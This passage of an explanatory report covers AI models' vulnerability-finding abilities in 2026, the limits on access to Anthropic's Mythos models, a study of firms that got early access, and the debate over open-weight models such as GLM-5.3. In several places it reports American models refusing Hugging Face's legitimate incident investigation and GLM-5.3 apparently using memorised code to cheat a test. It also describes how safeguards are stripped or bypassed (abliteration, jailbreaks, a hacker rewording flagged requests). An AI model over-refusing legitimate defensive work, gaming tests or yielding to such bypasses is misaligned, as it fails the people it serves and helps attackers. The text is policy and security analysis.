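The best head start also depends on the number of flaws. With one flaw instead of two, it is 12 rounds, or 84 days. Defenders in 2026 had thousands to fix, far more than the game can handle. The game also has only one AI company, so the attacker can never get an equally good model from another. The 168-day head start would have ended on 22 September. Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days, though with the dangerous abilities blocked, and opened Mythos models to individual applicants after 182 days.

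### The defenders who were not chosen

The game also has only one defender, who always gets the model. In reality, about 200 organisations had Mythos-level access in June, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands would probably need it.

Organisations without access object first that the AI companies are picking winners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that success in the security business used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while smaller competitors did not. Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added in June, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied its own test fairly. Anthropic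 may have a good reason, since a public list would show attackers which organisations to target.

The choice of countries raises a similar problem. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a list, obtained by the Financial Times, of 14 countries friendly to the United States, none of them in Africa or Latin America. NATO and ENISA reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

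The best reply to both complaints is that a patch protects people who never had the model. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Nairobi gets the same update as a bank in New York. But this protection covers only software that a chosen vendor maintains. It doesn't extend to a payroll program that a local company wrote for a few hundred customers, and cheaper exploits put such programs at more risk.

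Even so, the table of races suggests that a defender left out of the head start is better off than it would be under general release, provided attackers don't have the model. The attacker leads by 1.5 rounds when neither side has the new model and by 3.1 when both do. The maker of the payroll program has a real grievance against competitors that got early access, but by these figures, releasing Mythos Preview to everybody would have left the company worse off.

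Excluded researchers also worry about losing early warning of new attacks. One open-source security researcher told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that he studies the strongest models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. If he can't use American models, he may have no warning of what Chinese ones will bring. Axios also noted that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security firm Aisle claims that its own system does better in several tests. If so, exclusion harms researchers less than they fear, but attackers may also be less far behind, which makes the head start less valuable to everyone else.

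Anthropic has tried to reach more people without giving them the model itself. Since 21 August, it has let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan code they own. They get back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also announced that partners would build the model into security products on the same principle, and that $35 million in credits would go to open-source security. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the outcome.

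This is the most convincing answer to the charge of favouritism, because the hospital can benefit without having to prove that it is important. But a list of flaws is still sensitive. Someone could upload a stolen copy of a company's code, or code from an open-source library that they falsely claim as their own, and receive zero-days in it. Anthropic requires customers to scan only code they own, but this is hard to verify.

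### Bad judgements and stolen access

Vetting can admit criminals and reject honest defenders. Suppose 1,000 applicants include 10 criminals who have set up convincing companies. A review that catches nine out of ten criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants lets in one criminal and turns away about 50 defenders. A stricter review would admit fewer criminals but reject more defenders. One criminal with a model like Mythos 5 could exploit many flaws, while a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. It is therefore reasonable to be stricter about access for exploit-building and more generous with other uses, which is roughly how Anthropic's tiers work.

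Even a careful review of an organisation doesn't cover everything that happens inside it. Red Team Access allows 75 people per organisation, and any of them might sell what they find or lose a password. Members therefore have to replace their API keys, the codes their programs use to log in, at least every seven days. They must also run background checks and use login methods that resist phishing.

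In April 2026, news reports described a small group of outsiders who had used Mythos Preview without permission, apparently through a contractor. Such a breach was predictable. If each of 50 organisations had a 1% chance of letting somebody in, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 39%. With 200 organisations, it would be 87%. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between a bank and a small software foundation, but including more organisations to address complaints about exclusion also adds places from which access can leak.

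For defenders without the model, a leak creates the worst of the four races, in which the attacker leads by 6.1 rounds, or about six weeks. The harm depends heavily on how many attackers benefit and for how long. One group with a stolen login can attack a limited number of targets, and Anthropic can close the account once it notices, although the group keeps any exploits it has already built. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it indefinitely without classifiers or records, and could pass it on to everyone else.

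## What changed when a few firms had early access

Project Glasswing produced a record of how real firms used a head start, which simulations of attackers and defenders cannot provide. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used that record to compare firms that had access to Claude Mythos Preview with firms that did not. The firms with access disclosed far more flaws and did not become slower at fixing them. It is much harder to tell whether they also suffered fewer attacks.

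### Thirteen firms and the firms without access

Mosk studied the project's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any stage. Another group is 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Some of these may have received the model when Anthropic expanded the project in June, so comparisons with them stop in May. Mosk also added nine Russian firms, but they published only ten flaws in the whole period and did not affect the results.

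The data come from the CVE catalogue and China's national database. Mosk assigned each flaw to the firm whose product contained it and counted each firm's flaws for every month from October 2025 to September 2026. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. If disclosures had grown by 10% at the Chinese firms and by 140% at the Glasswing firms, the estimated effect would be 2.4/1.1 ≈ 2.18, a rise of 118%. In symbols,

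log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + general level that month + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before that. Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so this is about 36 more per firm per month.

The estimate assumes that without the model both groups would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk ran several checks:

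| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms (main estimate) | +120% |
| The same, leaving out any one Glasswing firm | +100% to +140% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese firms | about +90% |
| Allowing Glasswing firms their own growth trend since January 2024 | +99% |
| Separating out the release of Opus 4.6 in February | +63% |
| The 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May only | +40% |
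| A pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

Much of the gap with the 40% estimate probably comes from its shorter period. Compared with the Chinese firms, the estimates for the first two months of access were about 27% and 68%, and most of the rise came later. By then the partners also had newer models, including Mythos 5, while the Chinese firms could use nothing from Anthropic. The 120% is therefore better read as the effect of six months as an Anthropic partner, including free usage, than as the effect of Mythos Preview alone. The 63% is probably a little low, because the flaws that partners found in March count towards Opus 4.6, even though many partners were already trying Mythos Preview that month.

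Anthropic chose firms that make some of the world's most widely used software and have large security teams, so they could do more with a new tool than most organisations could. Results still varied widely among them. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation went from 9 to 10. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 to 719. It may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined in June, so its increase could be another effect of the model or a sign that firms could do as well without it.

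China's disclosure rules affect how many flaws Chinese firms publish, but the method compares growth, so a constant difference does not affect the result. If China had tightened the rules in April, the result would have been distorted. Mosk checked for such a change and found that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and that the share published through independent bodies barely changed. The check cannot detect flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

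### What the firms found and how fast they fixed it

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, meaning those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose by about as much. The increase was therefore not limited to memory errors like Pixmill's, which AI finds easily because a crash confirms them.

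The timing suggests that the firms were publishing newly found flaws rather than clearing out old reports. A vendor reserves a CVE number once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a release of old reports would have raised it. The firms' own teams also found 32 flaws per firm per month after the launch, up from 4.

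Mosk measured repair speed using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors, since the initiative records the dates of both its report and its advisory after the fix. The Glasswing firms did not slow down compared with other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes for flaws in these firms' software as quickly as before, typically within a day of publication.

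Fixes came as fast as before, which is good news, but they were already slow. Before the launch, only 28% of the Glasswing firms' fixes in this sample had come within 90 days of the report. The sample also leaves out flaws that still had no fix, so it would not show a growing backlog, and there may well be one. Anthropic said in May that its partners, about 50 organisations at the time, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms, and at that pace disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of organisations, but it suggests that these organisations, like open-source projects, have too few people to fix flaws.

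### Mozilla's busy April

Mozilla is not among the thirteen firms, but it also had early access and has explained what it did in unusual detail. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

Over the whole month, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the total. In addition to the 271 found by Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally among flaws Mythos Preview found in other releases, flaws other models found, and flaws found by older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found a little over 300 of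 the 423.

Mozilla credits the jump from 22 to 271 to both better models and a better system. The system, which it built between the two counts, sent agents to search one file each, made them prove every suspected flaw with a working test, removed duplicates and passed the rest to engineers. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. With the same model and the same list of flaws, Pixmill's two volunteers would have needed years to work through the list.

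Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws "high", which means that ordinary browsing could trigger them. The rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser with one of them alone. Mozilla generally does not build exploits to test this, and most attacks on Firefox need several flaws in a chain. For example, one of the reported flaws would have let a hijacked web page send a picture to the more trusted part of the browser. An attacker could use it only together with a flaw like Pixmill's missing check in the code that opens pictures.

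Firefox also shows why CVE counts can mislead. Mozilla itself found 316 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, including the 271, and recorded all of them under three CVE numbers. It has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors do not have to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves.

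The warning applies to Mosk's results too. Some of the eightfold rise in the firms' own finds could come from firms starting to publish flaws they would once have fixed quietly. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since flaws reported by outsiders also tripled, and a firm has less freedom to keep those out of the catalogue. But it does make the size of the increase less certain.

### Where the outside researchers went

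The independent researchers who earn bug bounties from large vendors did not receive Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms who had earned at least one credit in 2024, and compared them by the share of their work that year that was on those firms' code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it than those who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

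Mosk thinks the researchers moved to code where they weren't competing with the vendor's own AI. If so, early access indirectly helped firms that did not have it. For example, the maker of a payroll program might get attention from someone who used to look for flaws in Windows. This shift would also make the 120% estimate slightly too low, because the researchers who moved would have raised disclosures in the comparison groups.

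The effect on each person was small, however. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw reported in that code per person every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, since people selected because they had a productive year tend to report less afterwards.

Reports from outsiders as a whole rose from 18 to 54 per firm per month at these firms, and most of the increase came from people with no credits in 2024. Many of these newcomers may have been using public AI models, though the data cannot show this. The 57% reflects established specialists losing ground while the firms were receiving more outside reports than ever.

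### A smaller share of a larger number

Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws before publication or within a month after it. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the fall in the share does not show that the head start prevented two thirds of the attacks. Of the firms' flaws published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

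An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a group of firms discloses 500 flaws a month and attackers exploit 7 of them. The firms then get a better model and disclose 600 more:

| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 7 | 1.4% |
| After, if nothing changes for attackers | 1,100 | 7 | 0.6% |
| After, if the fixes prevent three attacks | 1,100 | 4 | 0.4% |
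| After, if the disclosures cause four attacks | 1,100 | 11 | 1.0% |

The share falls in all three cases, including the one in which early access made things worse. Mosk calls this dilution, and it is enough to explain the result. A 120% rise in disclosures, with no change in attacks, would lower the share from 1.42% to 0.65%. That accounts for 0.77 points of the 0.92-point fall that Mosk estimated, and the remaining 0.15 is well within the margin of error.

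Dilution is especially strong for zero-days because of how people discover them. Vendors often learn of an exploited zero-day by catching an attack, but when a model finds a flaw by reading code, usually nobody is exploiting it. Adding thousands of such flaws to the total almost automatically lowers the share that attackers were already exploiting.

The unchanged number of exploited flaws is still useful evidence, because more disclosure could have increased it. By May the Glasswing firms' disclosures had risen by at least two thirds. If attackers had exploited the extra flaws at the same rate as the old ones, the number exploited should have risen by about as much. Mosk's estimate, which compares these firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, is compatible with anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise in flaws exploited within three months, so attackers probably exploited the extra flaws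 at a lower rate. For exploitation within one month, the range is much wider and includes a doubling.

A widely used scoring system that predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days gave the extra flaws about the same scores as earlier ones. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds, in line with the rise in disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. This fits the data but is no reason to relax, because attackers can use AI to increase their capacity.

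To show that early access prevented attacks, a study would need to find fewer exploited zero-days in these firms' products than there would otherwise have been. That will take time, because the exploits attackers used in the summer of 2026 were largely built before the launch, and these firms have only about four exploited zero-days a month. If the project prevents a quarter of them, the expected number over six months falls from 24 to 18, but the actual count would typically vary by about 5 in either direction by chance. Over two years, the expected number falls from 96 to 72 and the typical chance variation is about 10, so the difference would begin to stand out.

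Better evidence could come from the attackers' side. If someone leaked another collection like Hacking Team's, researchers could count how many of its exploits had stopped working because of patches for flaws that AI found. The owner of a private stock like the one RAND studied could do the same count. A rise in the prices brokers pay for replacement exploits would also suggest that defenders were closing flaws attackers relied on.

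The Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for attacks. Security companies usually notice exploitation of those firms' products a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. In the main study period, only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws had known attacks within three months, against 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws. The 26 non-Chinese firms are a better match. With them as the comparison group, the fall in the share of flaws exploited was statistically significant over three months but not over one month. With the Chinese firms, it was significant over one month but not over three. Mosk sensibly treats the decline as suggestive.

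Neither comparison covers what happened on users' machines, because Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix but not when anyone installed it. The estimate for attacks that began after disclosure is also among the least precise in the study, and is consistent with anything from a large fall to nearly a tripling. It is therefore possible that the head start removed some future zero-days while giving attackers more n-days to use against slow updaters such as the hospital.

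### What Google counted

Google's figures cover the whole industry but have no comparison group. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, of which 25 were in Microsoft products, 11 in Google's, 8 in Apple's and 4 in Cisco's, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*. These four launch partners, all among the thirteen firms, accounted for more than half the total, so a head start that worked would eventually show in the yearly count.

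Attackers do not necessarily use the kinds of flaw that defenders are finding with AI. Browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historic low, while security and networking products made up almost a quarter. Charrier and colleagues think that stronger browser defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. Mozilla's 423 fixes came in a category where few attacks were being detected. The count for networking devices is probably too low as well, because most of those at the edge of a network cannot run software that detects intrusions.

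The September 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group found that both disclosure and exploitation had risen sharply. Monthly disclosures went from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the monthly averages for exploited flaws, from which the n-days follow by subtraction:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
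|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |

N-days nearly tripled from a low base and account for more than half of the increase. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on the 22 in August. Without that month, the 2026 average is about 9.4, not far above the 2025 figure. Google attributed the growth to attackers quickly exploiting serious known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*).

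This is compatible with Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk's count covers only the thirteen firms, and only flaws published by the end of May, while Google's covers every vendor and includes the summer. Mosk also measured changes relative to other large firms, so a rise in attacks that affected both groups equally would not appear in the estimate.

The two trends in Google's report do not by themselves show that AI caused either. The case that AI caused the rise in disclosures is good, because Mozilla's breakdown and Mosk's comparison both connect it to particular models, but other things also contributed. Greig notes that a handful of vendors, including TOTOLINK and Oracle, produced many of the year's disclosures, and that yearly submissions to the US vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before models could find flaws at scale.

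The case is weaker for exploitation. Attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits faster, which Google considers possible, but they may also have more serious flaws to choose from. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. With that increase, the number of attacks would rise even if attackers used the same tools and exploited the same fraction of serious flaws. Security companies may also have become better at noticing attacks.

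Individual cases give more direct evidence of AI's role than the totals do. The criminals' script that Google reported in May contained traces of the AI model that helped write it. On the defenders' side, an autonomous agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust, software that technicians use to control computers remotely. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

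Mascellino reports that Google considers the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend. Nobody has shown that the groups attacking BeyondTrust used AI themselves, or that any of them would have found the flaw without the disclosure. They may only have needed to read the announcement and attack customers who had not installed the patch.

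## Open-weight models and the case for general access

Defenders have a head start only until attackers get a model that is about as good. At the end of August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. GLM-5.3 builds some kinds of exploit almost as often as Mythos Preview does. Some people conclude that vetting users was pointless and that capable models should go to everyone, while others think the months before each such release are now more valuable.

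### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter that users have learned to evade, review a suspicious customer's records, close the account or withdraw the model. AISI warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters.

The only safeguard in a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and users can undo it. One technique, abliteration, removes whatever in the model produces refusals. According to jyn, the organisation DealignAI did this to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of GLM-5.3, and reported that the edited copy no longer refused any of a standard set of harmful requests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

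Many attackers don't need to go to that trouble. In July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where a criminal's request looks the same as a tester's.

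GLM-5.3 was not much stricter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Running a model privately still takes money. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, estimated that GLM-5.2 needs eight high-end data-centre chips. GLM-5.3-Flash needs much less, and jyn thought that $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware would run it around the clock. Criminal groups and some individuals can easily afford that.

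### How far behind the open models are

AISI measured the gap by giving open and closed models the same tests, matching each open model with a closed one that did about as well, and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it did this for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, the latter from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart a compiled program. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually required ten years of security experience. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. The table also includes CAISI's result, which combines several tests into one score.

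| Open model | Test | Closed model that did about as well | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It has more confidence in the results from short tasks than in those from simulated networks, because it has only a few such networks and a model can stall in one by losing track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

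Price matters too, because an attacker can run a cheaper model many more times on the same budget. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at its developer's list price, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

The gap differs in other tests. In April the security research site dualuse reported that GLM-5.1 had beaten Opus 4.6, then about two months old, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The site's own team had discovered these flaws, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The test was private and had only ten scenarios, but it used real flaws that the models were unlikely to have seen before.

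AISI cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the big improvement that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought in April. Early results suggested they might not. Later in July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it gained full control with none of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. It did complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a deeplearning.ai article, took Kimi K3's poor result as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". That conclusion was reasonable in August, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 soon made it outdated.

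### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, it said it would hold back the parameters for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. The downloaded model includes that training but not the screening and monitoring systems. As Axios noted, Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

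Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but not to fix many of the flaws it can find. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At the rate maintainers have been patching the flaws Anthropic reports, about 23 a week, they would fix about 46 of these in the two weeks before the release.

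By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was well behind at building exploits. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score, while Mythos 5 scored 78%. On ExploitGym it completed 130 tasks, with six hours allowed for each, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. Vonk gives the results:

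| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test, so GLM-5.3's 4% is a real change, though it still failed 96% of the time. An Anthropic researcher also ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour on it personally. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that read files from a visitor's computer. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment produced much the same kind of attack.

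The cheapest attack reported so far is probably less alarming than it sounds. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, describes a reliable attack on Chrome that the Flash version built for $20.40. But Epoch AI's far more expensive attempts on Chrome failed, so the cheap attack presumably exploited a known flaw or targeted only one part of the browser.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Leading closed models still did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

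In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it remembers, but that doesn't work for a flaw that was already in the original, like Pixmill's. Closed models also use memory this way, so the result is a reason to distrust this kind of test in general and is weak evidence of which model is ahead.

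By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it, according to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert has also argued that attackers need computing power and good supporting software as well as the downloaded model, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. A security consultant made a similar point about GLM-5.2 in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Criminals on Russian-language forums were eagerly discussing how to get round its refusals, but many of the AI-written exploits that researchers had seen in real attacks weren't very good.

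This is weak evidence against the more alarming predictions. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no records with any provider, so investigators would rarely know which model the attacker had used. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, but no one can attribute them to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published the model's parameters only at the end of that month.

### What defenders gain from general access

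Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control those tools. Pixmill's volunteers are an example, since Anthropic doesn't let individuals use Mythos to build exploits. With GLM-5.3, a volunteer can test how serious a flaw is the same evening, without applying for access or needing a passport.

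Even large organisations can need a model that doesn't refuse. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, Axios reported. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating a break-in means examining the attacker's code and working out what it does, which looks a lot like preparing an attack.

Local use also keeps information private. A hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to send another company the code and records of a system that handles patient data. AISI adds that nobody can change or withdraw a model that an organisation runs itself. When American export controls cut defenders off from Mythos 5 in June, a hospital running GLM-5.2 locally would have been unaffected.

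If more people have access to a capable model, they will also find more flaws. This alone helps less than it seems to, because thousands of known flaws are already waiting for a patch. It would help more if the people who found the flaws also wrote the fixes. The company behind the messaging app could use an open model to repair its own copy of Pixmill and then offer the tested patch to the volunteers.

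There is also a political argument for openness. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thinks the clearest reason for open models is to keep power from concentrating in a few hands (cited in Newsroom America, 2026). Someone could accept this argument even if open models made computers somewhat less secure.

### Why attackers may gain more

An attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Suppose a hospital has 300 devices and each has a 99% chance of being fully patched. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one device is open is

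1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An attacker who finds an open device in a hospital still has to reach it, move from it to something valuable and avoid notice, and any mistake may expose the attack. Well-separated networks make all of this harder. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its tests may overstate how far a model would get. But many hospitals aren't well defended either, and models suit this kind of attack because they can try every device without fatigue.

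Attackers can also benefit from a new model sooner than defenders. They can use it the day they download it, while defenders still have to get patches installed. jyn points out that updating critical systems often requires an in-person visit or a gradual rollout planned to avoid downtime. Giving everyone the model speeds up the search for vulnerabilities on both sides but barely speeds up the installation of patches. This is probably the best argument against general access, and it would be much weaker if patching became fast.

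The case against releasing open-weight models is weaker for machines that were already easy to attack. OpenAI wrote in April that criminals don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, because so many systems are old and inconsistently patched. If a much weaker model can already break into a photo kiosk, releasing GLM-5.3 adds little to its risk. The added danger is mainly to systems that older models couldn't break into.

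### Four answers to the open models

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published by Lawfare, Tom Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on securing systems instead. He expects that everyone will eventually have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Uren's main example involves closed models. A hacker in Ethiopia broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that the work was authorised. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren concluded that no one can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing what the user intends.

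That is a strong argument against relying on filters, but it supports vetting, which checks the user as well as the request. Anthropic's newer classifiers also block ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones, so claiming to be authorised should no longer be enough to get past them.

Saxe worries more about open models than Uren does, but wants closed ones to be easier to get. He argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had held back from using the best models because the companies kept records that could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk by giving attackers a private alternative, so he thought it made no sense to deny defenders Mythos, which runs where its developer can watch for misuse. He would accept that some attackers get closed models too.

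Saxe is probably right that records deter some people, though they did not deter Uren's hacker. A company that reads its records after an attack can only close the account, and the attacker keeps the exploit. Saxe also wrote that defenders were fixing flaws much faster than attackers were exploiting new zero-days. The counts from Anthropic and Google support this, but the number of reported flaws with no patch keeps growing, and an attacker with a better model could find those flaws.

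Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, treated the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. In mid-August, he predicted in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reported that he had linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman advised companies to give their security teams an AI agent at once and start on the flaws they already knew about. As an example, he had a public OpenAI model check his personal website. It found 13 problems in 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour.

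Ten days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), agreed with Brockman that defenders should be strengthened, but wanted to do this through open models as well as paid services. He thought the real danger was the gap in resources between attackers and defenders.

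Fasano and colleagues made Anthropic's case at the end of September, arguing that restricting Mythos Preview had given trusted defenders a useful head start and that GLM-5.3 now significantly increased what malicious people could do. They accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders too, and mainly objected to its weak safeguards. Stronger safeguards would make casual misuse harder, but as long as a user can remove them for about $1,200, they can't restrict an open model the way classifiers restrict a closed one.

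All four want defenders to use AI sooner and to fix vulnerabilities faster. They disagree mostly about whether it is worth keeping the best closed models from attackers for the few months before an open model catches up.

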